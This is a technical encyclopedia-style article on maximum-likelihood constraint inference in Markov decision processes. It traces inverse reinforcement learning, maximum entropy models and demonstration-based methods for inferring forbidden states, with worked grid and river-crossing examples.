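# Maximum-likelihood constraint inference in Markov decision processes

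## Decision processes, demonstrations and the inference of rewards (to 2010)

Maximum-likelihood constraint inference is a method for inferring, from recorded behaviour, which states or actions were off limits to the person or machine that produced it. The observer already knows the demonstrator's goals and how the environment responds to each action, and has to infer only the prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry (2019) named the method and gave the first algorithm for it in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They built it largely from techniques that control engineers and computer scientists had developed for the related problem of inferring a demonstrator's goals.

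### A grid with six cells

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a starting state (or a distribution over several), transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state, and a reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the transitions are deterministic.

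Take two rows of three cells:

```
A   B   C
S   M   G
```

A walker starts at S and wants to reach G. The walker can step only right, up or down, and stops on reaching G. Every step earns a reward of −1, so shorter walks are better. The top row is gravel.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to end, such as "S, right, M, right, G". A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the walker under study. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and these probabilities may change as time runs out. A feature is a number that describes a state-action pair. Here "distance" is 1 for every step and "gravel" is 1 for every step that begins in the top row, so the direct walk has feature counts of 2 and 0, while the walk all the way round the top has 4 and 3. Most work on inferring rewards assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. In the grid,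 the weights are −1 on distance and 0 on gravel. Models of longer tasks often include a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less, but the grid example doesn't need one.

If the walker must arrive within four steps, six trajectories qualify. The direct one, S-M-G, has a total reward of −2. The other five take four steps each and have a total reward of −4: S-A-B-C-G, S-A-B-M-G, S-A-S-M-G, S-M-B-M-G and S-M-B-C-G. Only S-A-B-C-G avoids M.

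### From behaviour back to reward

Planning derives a policy from a reward. Work on the reverse problem, inferring the reward from a policy, dates back to at least the 1960s. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the equations and inequalities that constrained it, and looked for the criterion that the policy optimized. Constraint inference later took the criterion as given and looked for missing inequalities. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) sought every performance index under which a given control law is optimal. For linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable, he showed that a stable control law is optimal for some such loss exactly when its "return difference", a measure of how far feedback damps the effect of variations in the components, is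 at least one in absolute value at every frequency.

The test is informative because it can fail, and it can fail only because Kalman restricted the losses so severely. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA on what human operators might be optimising, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) warned that a free choice of loss function can make any control system "optimal", even an unstable one.

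Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended the problem to MDPs in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that the observed policy would maximise, whereas reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a high reward. Ng and Russell first described all the rewards that fit a known policy, then gave three algorithms, the last of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories.

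Many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action has a higher expected return than the one the policy takes. With the policy and the transitions fixed, both sides of each comparison are linear in the reward, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them for any policy, because every action then has the same return. Doubling a reward that satisfies them, or adding two that do, gives another that does. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue and dealt with it by heuristics, choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

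The walker shows the same thing. Ten recordings of S-M-G fit a reward of −1 per step, and also −2 per step, zero, or −1 per step with a further −50 for each step on gravel. Doubling the reward never changes which policy is best, but adding the gravel penalty can. If the walker starts at A instead of S, three routes to G tie under the plain reward, while only the route straight back down through S is optimal under the gravel penalty. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that rewards which fit the same demonstrations may lead to different behaviour only in states that the demonstrations never reach. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner free to impose any transition dynamics can recover the reward as fully as theory permits, with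 a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically, but such experiments are impossible when the learner has only old recordings.

### The maximum entropy model

One earlier remedy was to match the learner's average feature counts to the demonstrator's, without recovering the true reward. If the reward is linear in those features, equal counts mean equal performance. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that this too is ambiguous, because many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same counts. They resolved the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among all those that match the counts. This choice adds no assumptions beyond the match.

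For deterministic transitions the derivation is short. Write f(ξ) for the feature counts of a trajectory ξ, f̃ for the demonstrator's average counts and p(ξ) for the probability to be found. The task is to maximise

−Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ), subject to Σ p(ξ) f(ξ) = f̃ and Σ p(ξ) = 1.

Attach a vector of multipliers θ to the first condition and a multiplier μ to the second, differentiate with respect to each p(ξ), and set the result to zero:

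−log p(ξ) − 1 + θ·f(ξ) + μ = 0.

So p(ξ) equals exp(θ·f(ξ)) times a constant that is the same for every trajectory. The multipliers act as reward weights, and θ·f(ξ) as the trajectory's reward. Scobee and Sastry write the scale of the reward as a separate number, β:

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(β R(ξ′)) over all feasible trajectories ξ′.

An infeasible trajectory has probability zero.

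The optimality parameter β measures how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At β = 0 all six walks in the grid have probability 1/6. At β = 1 the direct walk has probability 0.60 and each detour 0.08. At β = 3 the direct walk has probability 0.99, and as β grows without limit the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so many papers, including Scobee and Sastry's, fold β into the reward and omit the symbol.

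The partition function, Z, makes the probabilities add to one. At β = 1 it is e⁻² + 5e⁻⁴, or about 0.227. One trajectory affects the probability of another only through Z. Removing a walk from the feasible set lowers Z and raises the probability of every remaining walk by the same factor.

Every feasible trajectory has a positive probability, so the model can accommodate an occasional clumsy demonstration. Demonstrations can now also count against the zero reward, which makes the six feasible walks equally likely. Ten direct walks in a row are more than 300,000 times as probable under a reward of −1 per step (with β = 1) as under zero. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that the familiar objection about constant rewards does not hold in the maximum entropy setting.

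Ziebart and colleagues fit the unknown weights by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient is the difference between the observed feature counts and those expected under the model, so gradient ascent stops when the two are equal. If transitions are deterministic, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum.

Competing models at the time assigned a probability to each action based on the best reward obtainable after it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this approach with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch. The action-based model gives a probability of one half to the route that shares no stretch with the others, and one quarter to each of the other two. The maximum entropy model compares whole trajectories, so it gives each route one third.

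They then tested the model on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They represented the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states, and used GPS traces from 25 drivers over twelve weeks as demonstrations. After learning weights for 22 road features, the model predicted routes for 7,403 held-out trips. Its predictions shared 78.8% of their distance with the route the driver took, against 77.7% for the better of two action-based variants, 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. The lead over the action-based model is statistically significant but only about one percentage point. The gap is clearer in the probability each model assigned to the routes drivers took, which is the quantity constraint inference uses. The average log probability was −6.85, against −7.91 for the action-based model.

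The model in "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008) is exact when transitions are deterministic. For random transitions, the paper offered an approximation, which Ziebart replaced in 2010 with the maximum causal entropy model.

### Two passes through the grid

Six walks are easy to list, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the time allowed, so in a larger problem the algorithm has to compute its probabilities without listing every trajectory.

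The backward pass starts at the deadline, where G has a weight of 1 and every other cell has a weight of 0, since a walker who is still elsewhere with no steps left has failed. The pass then moves back one step at a time, and a cell's new weight is the sum, over its actions, of the exponentiated reward of the step times the weight of the cell it leads to. Each weight therefore totals the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from that cell in the remaining steps, and the weight of S with four steps left is Z. The weights also give the policy, because the walker takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the cell's weight. From S with four steps left and β = 1, the probabilities are 0.76 for right and 0.24 for up. Gleave and Toyer present the same calculation in logarithms as "soft" value iteration, which is the standard planning recursion with a smoothed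 maximum in place of the hard one.

The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 on S and moves it through the grid according to that policy. After one step, 0.76 of it is on M and 0.24 on A. Summing the probability on each cell over all time steps gives the expected number of visits, which is then used to compute the expected feature counts. M receives exactly one visit per walk on average, even though 8% of walks miss it, because the walk S-M-B-M-G crosses it twice.

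Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the forward pass published in 2008 computes the expected visits only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They also found that most public implementations had copied the approximation. Their exact replacement learned better rewards in their experiments.

The backward recursion also shows that many different rewards still produce the same policy. For an observed policy π in a problem with discount factor γ, and any choice of state values V, the recursion returns π when run on the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], where E averages over the next state s′. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) states that behaviour determines the reward only up to an arbitrary choice of value function.

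### Prohibitions and penalties

Some limits on behaviour are hard to express as rewards. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general-purpose MDP for cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road is subject to a speed limit of 100 km/h, and its engine cannot manage more than 4 m/s². Although one limit is legal and the other physical, both are hard constraints in the MDP, meaning sets of state-action pairs that may never occur, whatever their reward. The speed limit rules out every pair whose state has a speed above 100 km/h, and the engine limit rules out every pair whose action has an acceleration above 4 m/s².

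For a driver who merely dislikes speed, the dislike is a penalty in the reward, and the driver will still speed when late enough. Under the maximum entropy model, a penalty of c multiplies the weight of an offending trajectory by exp(−βc). With β = 1 and c = 3, the trajectory keeps about 5% of its weight, so it becomes rare but stays possible. A hard constraint sets the weight to zero and removes the trajectory from Z. The two converge as c grows, and whether data can be used to distinguish a prohibition from a very steep penalty is a separate question. Soft constraints lie between penalties and hard constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines them as allowing single trajectories to incur a cost as long as the average stays under a threshold.

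Inferring rewards and prohibitions together is more ambiguous than IRL, because many combinations of the two explain the same demonstrations. Most work on constraints therefore holds the reward fixed, as Liu and colleagues note. The observer starts from a nominal model, an MDP with known dynamics and a known reward but without the unknown prohibitions, and tries to infer those prohibitions.

Suppose five recordings of the walker all show S-A-B-C-G, the long way round over the gravel. With a reward of −1 per step and β = 1, the nominal model gives five such walks a probability of about three in a million. IRL would explain the recordings by revising the reward, perhaps to one that favors gravel. If the reward is not in doubt, something must have kept the walker off the short route. A ban on entering M would account for all five recordings, as would a pair of bans on stepping right from S and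 stepping down from B.

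## Reading a constraint from a better path not taken (2018)

If the walker is a perfect optimiser, the observer can find the constraint from one recording of S-A-B-C-G, without using probabilities. The walker would have taken the shorter walk, S-M-G, if it were allowed, so S-M-G must break an unknown constraint. S, A, B, C and G must be permitted, because the walker stood on them. If the constraints are bans on cells, M must be banned.

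In general, let U be the unknown set of forbidden states and ξ* the demonstration. Then ξ* contains no state in U, and every feasible trajectory ξ with R(ξ) > R(ξ*) contains at least one. A trajectory that ties with the demonstration may or may not contain one. The conclusion also depends on what kinds of constraint are possible. If a ban can cover a single move, then a ban on either of the two undemonstrated moves in the direct walk, right from S or right from M, would explain the recording.

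The same thing happens with cells on a wider grid:

```
A   B   C   D   E
S   K   L   N   G
```

Suppose the walker goes from S to G along the top, in six steps. The only better walk takes four steps straight along the bottom, through K, L and N. At least one of those three cells is forbidden, but seven combinations of forbidden cells fit. If a recording of a different task then shows the walker going from S to C through K and L, both of those cells are permitted, so N must be forbidden.

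### Sampling the better paths

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this deduction into an algorithm for robots, which move through continuous space and have too many possible paths to list. The paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The observer knows the cost function, the dynamics, the limits on the robot's controls, and the start and goal of each task. The tasks may differ but must share the same unsafe set.

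The algorithm first samples trajectories that have a lower cost than a demonstration and obey all the known limits. It uses hit-and-run sampling, which starts from a trajectory in this set, picks a random direction, moves a random distance along it without leaving the set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set uniformly. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the set is an ellipsoid, and a quadratic equation gives the furthest allowed move in each direction. Other systems need a slower search along the chosen direction.

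The algorithm then divides the space into cells and assigns each a 1 for unsafe or a 0 for safe. The values along a demonstration must sum to 0, and those along each lower-cost trajectory must sum to at least 1. An integer program, an optimisation over whole numbers, searches for an assignment that meets these conditions.

Long trajectories reveal little about the constraint. The wider grid above has ten cells, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible unsafe sets. The better path through K, L and N rules out only the 128 sets that contain none of those three cells, whereas a better path with a single new cell would rule out 512. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and resample short stretches of it, sometimes a single point. If costs add up step by step, lowering the cost of a stretch always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory.

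To find cells that are certainly unsafe, the algorithm marks each undemonstrated cell as safe in turn and looks for an assignment consistent with the data. If there is none, the cell is unsafe in every consistent assignment.

### How far the deduction reaches

The same paper proves that, however many demonstrations there are, an observer can prove a state unsafe only if it lies in an outer shell of the unsafe set, no thicker than the longest step the system can take. This is because the observer must know that all the other states on some better path are safe, so the unsafe state is one step away from a safe one. In continuous time, the shell shrinks to the boundary of the unsafe set.

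Demonstrations give even less information under some cost functions. If cost is path length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no information about constraints on either side of it. Restrictive dynamics have a similar effect, because if a system can get from start to goal in only one way, the demonstrator had no better path to reject.

For discrete-time systems, the 2018 paper guarantees that the cells the algorithm proves unsafe are in fact unsafe if the unsafe set is at least one step thick. Chou's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, which collects this line of work, instead requires that no grid cell contain both safe and unsafe states. If some cells contain both, the cells proven unsafe may extend past the true boundary by at most the radius of the largest cell.

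The clearest test used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe set, moves in eight directions and path length as the cost. The grid is small enough for Chou and colleagues to enumerate every better path and count the unsafe sets that fit, out of about 33.5 million at the start:

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations alone | Sets that also explain the better paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
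| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The better paths cut the final count by a factor of nearly 100. The last three sets differ only in two cells, and no further task could distinguish them, because every better path that crosses one of these cells also crosses the other.

In continuous space, Chou and colleagues recovered another U-shaped set with zero error for a point that moves freely in the plane. Sampling 300,000 trajectories took about 11.5 minutes. For a simplified car with a limited turning rate, the error was near zero, but sampling took two hours. They also recovered a limit on terrain slope exactly from one demonstration, by dividing the range of slopes into cells. The error was largest for human drivers in a simulator, who did not drive optimally.

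The low errors make the deduction look more powerful than it was. In the tests on the point and the car, the integer program also minimised an "energy" that penalises differences between neighbouring cells, and this preference for smooth shapes settled cells that the data left undecided. The cells that the algorithm could prove unsafe covered much less of the true set. For instance, it could not prove cells unsafe near the long straight edges of the U, because no shorter path there has just one state inside the set.

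The thesis also illustrates why a recovered constraint can be more useful than a penalty that fits the same data. A reward that replaces the constraint with a penalty reproduces the demonstration, but once the start or the goal changes, the best path under that reward crosses the unsafe set.

### Shapes and local optima

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the grid method can prove a cell safe only if a demonstration visits it. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the cells with shapes such as boxes, whose edges are the unknowns. A state is provably unsafe if every box that fits the data contains it, even if no sampled path went there. On a U-shaped set, the grid method made no mistakes but covered little of the space, while three boxes could reproduce the U exactly.

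The method assumes a shape for the constraint. With only two boxes, it at one point marked safe states as unsafe. Its guarantee requires at least as many boxes as the true set needs, and the demonstrations cannot establish that number because they may never touch some part of the constraint.

Both methods also require demonstrations close to the best possible path. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes only that no small change allowed by the constraints would improve the path. Such a path satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test from optimisation theory. These conditions require the gradient of the cost to cancel against a weighted sum of the gradients of the constraints, where the weight on an inequality constraint is zero unless the path reaches its boundary. Engineers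 normally use the conditions to find a path under known constraints, but Chou and colleagues fix the path and solve for the constraints. They therefore no longer need to sample better trajectories, but they need the dynamics as explicit equations.

Local optimality is weaker evidence of a constraint than global optimality. If two demonstrations bend around a box, a line of zero thickness that touches each path at its bend would be enough to make both locally optimal, so local optimality doesn't prove that any area is unsafe. Global optimality would rule out the line, because shorter paths pass on its other side. Chou and colleagues prove that locally optimal demonstrations never reveal more of the unsafe set than globally optimal ones, provided that whoever observes the globally optimal ones has access to every better trajectory.

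In practice the observer has only a sample, and the ranking can reverse. In one test, people in virtual reality guided a seven-jointed robot arm through five drink deliveries. Fifteen unknown numbers described the edges of the bar and cabinet, the permitted tilt of the drink, and a zone around the customer. The KKT method found these numbers in 17.2 seconds and recovered the safe and unsafe sets in full. The sampling method never identified the bar top and cabinet as unsafe. The KKT method also did better on a simulated quadrotor with 23 unknown numbers and six demonstrations, although it was given only a range for the cost weights, while the sampling method was given their exact values.

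The 2020 paper also shows how much the deduction depends on knowing the reward. In one example, the cost has only two unknown weights, but they may be negative. The demonstrator might therefore be taking detours to make the path as long as possible, not to avoid an obstacle, so the method cannot prove any constraint. In another, the cost has 20 unknown weights, all positive, so every candidate cost penalises length and the method recovers the whole constraint. The deduction works only if no permitted cost would make the detour attractive for its own sake.

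### Scoring rules against random behaviour

Some rules cannot be expressed as a set of forbidden cells. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe a robot that must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it has stepped in blue water, it must also cross a brown drying tile before recharging. So whether the robot may enter the yellow tile depends on where it has been. They represent each such rule as a Boolean specification, which is a set of acceptable trajectories, and combine two rules by taking the intersection of their sets.

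They then score each specification with the principle of maximum entropy. Let p be the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy it and q the probability that random actions would. The resulting model starts from random behaviour, multiplies the probability of every satisfying trajectory by p/q, and multiplies that of every other trajectory by (1−p)/(1−q). For N demonstrations the score, a log-likelihood relative to random behaviour, is

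N [p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q))],

and a specification with p below q is excluded. If every demonstration complies, the score is N log(1/q), so it rewards rules that the demonstrator always keeps and chance rarely does.

In the six-cell grid, a walker who chooses at random among the available moves has an 11/16 probability of reaching G within four steps and a 1/8 probability of doing so without entering M. One recording of S-A-B-C-G is therefore 5.5 times as probable under "reach G without entering M" as under "reach G", and five recordings are 5.5⁵, or about 5,000, times as probable.

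Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the score on the recharging robot, which already had the rule about lava. Their program searched 930 candidates for the missing rule, using five demonstrations. Computing q is slow, but if one specification contains another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the narrower one never scores lower, so the program can skip the wider one. It computed q for 172 candidates and found the rule against recharging while wet in about 95 seconds.

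The shortcut also shows that a specification permitting only the demonstrated trajectories would outscore every wider rule they satisfy, because narrower rules score higher. The highest-scoring rule is sensible only because the list of candidates leaves such specifications out.

A learned reward was less dependable on this task. Maximum entropy IRL, applied to the simpler task without water, produced a reward whose best path avoided the lava. But after the experimenters removed one recharging tile, the best path under the same reward went through the lava.

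Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) later used a compact encoding of the MDP in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* to cut the running time of the calculations from exponential to polynomial in trajectory length. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, searched classes of rules too large to list, such as finite automata.

### Many sets fit

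Random behaviour is the wrong baseline for a demonstrator with a known reward, because the observer already knows that the walker wants to reach G quickly. The deductive method uses the reward, but it only sorts unsafe sets into those that fit and those that do not. Chou acknowledges in the thesis that recovering a unique unsafe set may be fundamentally impossible, and proposes an energy function to express prior knowledge, for example that the set is in one piece.

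Scobee and Sastry object that the method does not specify which function to use. The smoothness energy from the 2018 experiments illustrates the problem. In the ten-cell grid, after the first recording, banning K, L or N alone creates three mismatched pairs of neighbouring cells, and every larger combination creates at least four. Ranking by this energy therefore favours a single ban but leaves a three-way tie, and the ranking reflects the geometry of the grid rather than anything the walker did. Scobee and Sastry propose ranking the candidates by how probable each makes the demonstrations.

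## Ranking constraints by how likely they make the demonstrations (2019 to 2020)

We need a common unit to compare a ban on a place with a ban on a kind of move. Scobee and Sastry use the state-action pair, since every hard constraint is a set of such pairs. The six-cell grid has nine pairs: right and up from S and from M, right and down from A and from B, and down from C.

A state constraint contains every state-action pair with a particular state, so a ban on M is the set {(M, right), (M, up)}. An action constraint contains every pair with a particular action, so a ban on stepping up is {(S, up), (M, up)}. A feature constraint contains every pair for which a particular feature is positive, so a ban on gravel consists of the five pairs that begin in the top row. Larger constraints are unions of these. For example, the 100 km/h speed limit is a union of state constraints, one for each state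 with a higher speed. If the model has a feature that is positive only above 100 km/h, the same limit is a single feature constraint.

Rules that depend on earlier steps, like the recharging robot's rule about drying off, do not fit this definition.

Features come in different units, and states and actions are not features, so Scobee and Sastry represent all three with indicators that can only be 0 or 1. Each original feature gets an indicator that is 1 when the feature is above zero. Each state and each action gets an indicator that is 1 only for that state or action. The six-cell grid has two features, six states and three actions, which makes 11 indicators. A minimal constraint bans one state, action or feature by requiring its indicator to stay at 0 for the whole trajectory. The observer can then evaluate a ban on M, on stepping up or on gravel in the same way, by calculating the probability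 that an unconstrained walker would break it at least once.

### Actions that lead to dead ends

Imposing a constraint C on an MDP means deleting actions. If A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, the constrained MDP offers only

A_C(s) = A(s) without every action a for which (s, a) is in C.

The rewards and transitions stay the same. A ban on M leaves M with no actions, but the walker can still step right from S and get stuck in M. Scobee and Sastry call a state without actions "empty" and count any trajectory that visits one as invalid. When transitions are deterministic, a walker who respects the constraint can foresee reaching an empty state, so Scobee and Sastry also delete every action that leads to one. This may empty other states, so they repeat the step until nothing changes.

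A ban on stepping down shows why one round is not enough. Down is the only action in C, so C becomes empty. Stepping right from B leads to C, so that action must be removed too. B had only right and down, so it also becomes empty, which removes right from A and up from M. A is now empty, which removes up from S. Banning one action therefore closes the whole top row and leaves S-M-G as the only walk.

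A ban on stepping up leaves the same single walk, and so does a ban on gravel. No recording of this task could separate the three, because they permit exactly the same behaviour. (If actions have random outcomes, an action may lead to a dead end only some of the time, and it is less clear whether to delete it.)

### From Bayes' rule to eliminated mass

The observer wants to know how probable each constraint C is, given the set of demonstrations D. By Bayes' rule,

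P(C | D) = P(D | C) P(C) / P(D).

P(D) is the same for every constraint. Scobee and Sastry assume a uniform prior, so P(C) is the same too. The most probable constraint is then the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, hence "maximum likelihood".

The maximum entropy model supplies P(D | C). Suppose there are N independent demonstrations, ξ₁ to ξ_N. If C permits all of them, then

P(D | C) = exp(βR(ξ₁)) × … × exp(βR(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

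where Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) over the trajectories that C leaves feasible. If C forbids even one demonstration, P(D | C) is zero.

The numerator depends only on the rewards of the demonstrations, which no constraint alters. So among the constraints that permit every demonstration, the best is the one with the smallest Z(C). Let Z₀ be the partition function of the nominal model. Then

Z(C) = Z₀ − Σ exp(βR(ξ)), summed over the trajectories that C forbids.

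Dividing any term of that sum by Z₀ gives the trajectory's probability under the nominal model. The eliminated mass E(C) is the total of these probabilities, so Z(C) = Z₀(1 − E(C)), and

P(D | C) = P(D | no constraint) / (1 − E(C))^N.

The best constraint is therefore the one that eliminates the most probability mass without forbidding any demonstration. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, express the same relation as a rescaling: adding a constraint that allows every demonstration multiplies the likelihood of each by 1/F, where F is the new normalising constant divided by the old one. With deterministic transitions, F is 1 − E(C), where E(C) is the mass that constraint C eliminates.

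The five recordings of S-A-B-C-G set ten of the 11 indicators to 1, so the ban on M is the only minimal constraint they do not contradict. The ban eliminates every walk except the recorded one, and the eliminated walks have a total probability of 0.92. This raises the probability of the five recordings from about three in a million to 1.

E(C) comes entirely from the nominal model, so the demonstrations affect the ranking only by ruling out candidates. The remaining candidates keep the same order whatever the demonstrator did. More recordings of the same walk widen the gaps in likelihood between candidates but never reorder them.

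Striking out also eliminates a constraint after a single violation. If a driver keeps to the speed limit on 99 trips and breaks it on one, the method rules out the limit. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and say that a less restrictive constraint may then take its place. Scobee's doctoral dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), states the underlying assumption that someone has already discarded the recordings that broke a relevant rule.

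### Three ways across a river

Suppose a commuter can cross a river by tunnel, bridge or ferry, with rewards of −1, −2 and −3. At β = 1, the nominal model gives the tunnel a probability of 0.665, the bridge 0.245 and the ferry 0.090. An observer records five crossings, all by bridge. Without any constraint, the probability of these five crossings is 0.245⁵, or about 0.0009.

The recordings rule out a ban on the bridge, which leaves the tunnel and the ferry. Forbidding the tunnel eliminates a probability mass of 0.665. The bridge's probability rises to 0.245/0.335 = 0.731, and the likelihood of the five crossings rises by a factor of (1/0.335)⁵, or about 238. Forbidding the ferry eliminates only 0.090, so the bridge's probability rises to 0.269 and the likelihood rises by a factor of 1.6. A ban on the ferry would not explain why the commuter never took the tunnel.

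How far apart the two bans are depends on β:

| β | Probability of the bridge with no ban | Likelihood gain from forbidding the tunnel | Likelihood gain from forbidding the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 238 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 3.3 million | 1.01 |

At β = 0 the commuter ignores the rewards, so the tunnel's advantage makes no difference and the two bans tie. As β grows, the ranking approaches the deduction of Chou and colleagues, in which only better paths count as evidence. A near-perfect optimiser would never have taken the ferry anyway, so banning it does not help explain the demonstrations. At intermediate values of β, banning worse options also makes the demonstrations somewhat more likely.

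The likelihood can also rank candidates that the deduction leaves tied. In the ten-cell grid, the walker went from S to G along the top, and a ban on K, L or N alone would explain the detour. If the walker has to arrive within six steps, 15 walks reach G, which are the direct one and 14 detours of six steps each. Banning either K or N leaves three of these walks, while banning L, in the middle of the row, leaves four. The recorded walk therefore has a probability of 1/3 if K or N is forbidden and 1/4 if L is.

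Odds of four to three are weak evidence, and K and N still tie. But the order now reflects what a walker would probably have done under each ban, which the smoothness energy did not measure.

### Where the nominal model comes from

The 238-fold gain depends on the assumed rewards. Suppose the commuter dislikes tunnels, and the tunnel's true reward is −3. Five bridge crossings then have a probability of 0.06 with nothing forbidden. An observer who still believes the reward is −1 will wrongly infer that the tunnel is forbidden. In general, the method turns errors in the nominal reward into false constraints whenever the demonstrations don't violate those constraints.

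Scobee and Sastry distinguish two sources of nominal models, one of which is a generic model of a broad class of systems, such as an MDP for cars with speeds up to 500 km/h. Its reward is usually simple, such as minimising travel time or energy use. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) defend such rewards in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a designer can usually specify the task and struggles only to list what to avoid. The inferred constraints then specialise the generic model to one car on one road. They include both legal and physical limits without distinguishing them, because the likelihood depends only on which trajectories are missing, not on why they are missing.

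A baseline model describes a particular system at a time when the observer understood it well. Ordinary IRL can learn the reward from behaviour recorded at that time, and the inferred constraints represent whatever has changed since. Scobee and Sastry took this approach with people walking across a floor, first when it was empty and then with an obstacle on it. A baseline helps prevent the tunnel mistake, because if the commuter had always avoided the tunnel, the learned reward would already include the dislike. This approach requires a second set of recordings, made before the constraint existed.

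### Everything undemonstrated

Each candidate so far bans only one thing. If the observer can also forbid both the tunnel and the ferry, the bridge's probability becomes 1, which no other constraint can exceed.

The same happens in every MDP. Adding pairs to a constraint never makes a forbidden trajectory feasible again, so the eliminated mass can only grow or stay the same. The largest constraint that permits all the demonstrations forbids every pair they do not contain, so it eliminates at least as much mass as any other constraint that permits them. Scobee and Sastry point out that this trivial solution is always optimal if the candidate set includes every possible set of pairs.

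The ten-cell grid shows that the trivial solution can be wrong. Forbidding K, L and N together gives the recorded walk along the top a probability of 1, while the best single ban gives it 1/3. But K and L are open, as the recorded walk from S to C showed.

It also appears when nothing is forbidden. For ten recordings of the direct walk, S-M-G, in the six-cell grid, the nominal model at β = 3 already gives a joint probability of 0.88. Closing the top row raises this to 1, a gain of 13%, which is very weak evidence that the row is forbidden. A rule that picks the constraint with the highest likelihood closes the row anyway, because it ignores the size of the gain.

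The uniform prior makes matters worse. The six-cell grid has nine state-action pairs and so 2⁹ = 512 possible constraints. Giving each constraint the same prior probability assumes that every pair has an even chance of being forbidden, which few people would believe of a road or a kitchen.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, trace the problem to the entropy in the model. The model gives every reachable state some probability, so forbidding any state that the demonstrator happened not to visit always makes the demonstrations more likely. They object that the resulting constraints forbid whatever the demonstrator did not do, rather than only what is unsafe, and will probably generalise poorly to a new reward.

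Generalising is much of the reason for learning a constraint. A penalty that fits the demonstrations can fail when the start or the goal changes, and Liu and colleagues show that it can also fail when the reward does. In their example, the demonstrator always takes a path worth 9 over one worth 10. A penalty of 1 + η on a state along the path worth 10 would explain this choice. But if a new task lowers the value of the demonstrated path to 9 − 2η, the penalised path is best at 9 − η, and an agent with the penalty enters the state, which a ban would still prevent.

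The trivial solution also keeps the agent out of that state, but it rules out nearly everything else too. If it were learned from ten walks along the bottom of the six-cell grid, it would make any later task that requires reaching A, B or C impossible.

### Narrowing the candidate set

Kim and colleagues cite Scobee and Sastry among earlier work that "will often learn overly conservative constraints". Maximizing the likelihood does have this problem when nothing limits the candidate constraints, but Scobee and Sastry raise it in their 2020 paper and discuss three ways to avoid it.

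One way to exclude the trivial solution is to choose constraints from a library of plausible ones, drawn up from knowledge of the system. In 2018, Scobee, Sastry and others built such a library using reachability theory, a method for calculating where a system can get to from a given state. With it they computed a family of sets that were likely to be unsafe. A library excludes the trivial solution as long as nobody adds it, but it also excludes any true constraint that nobody thought of.

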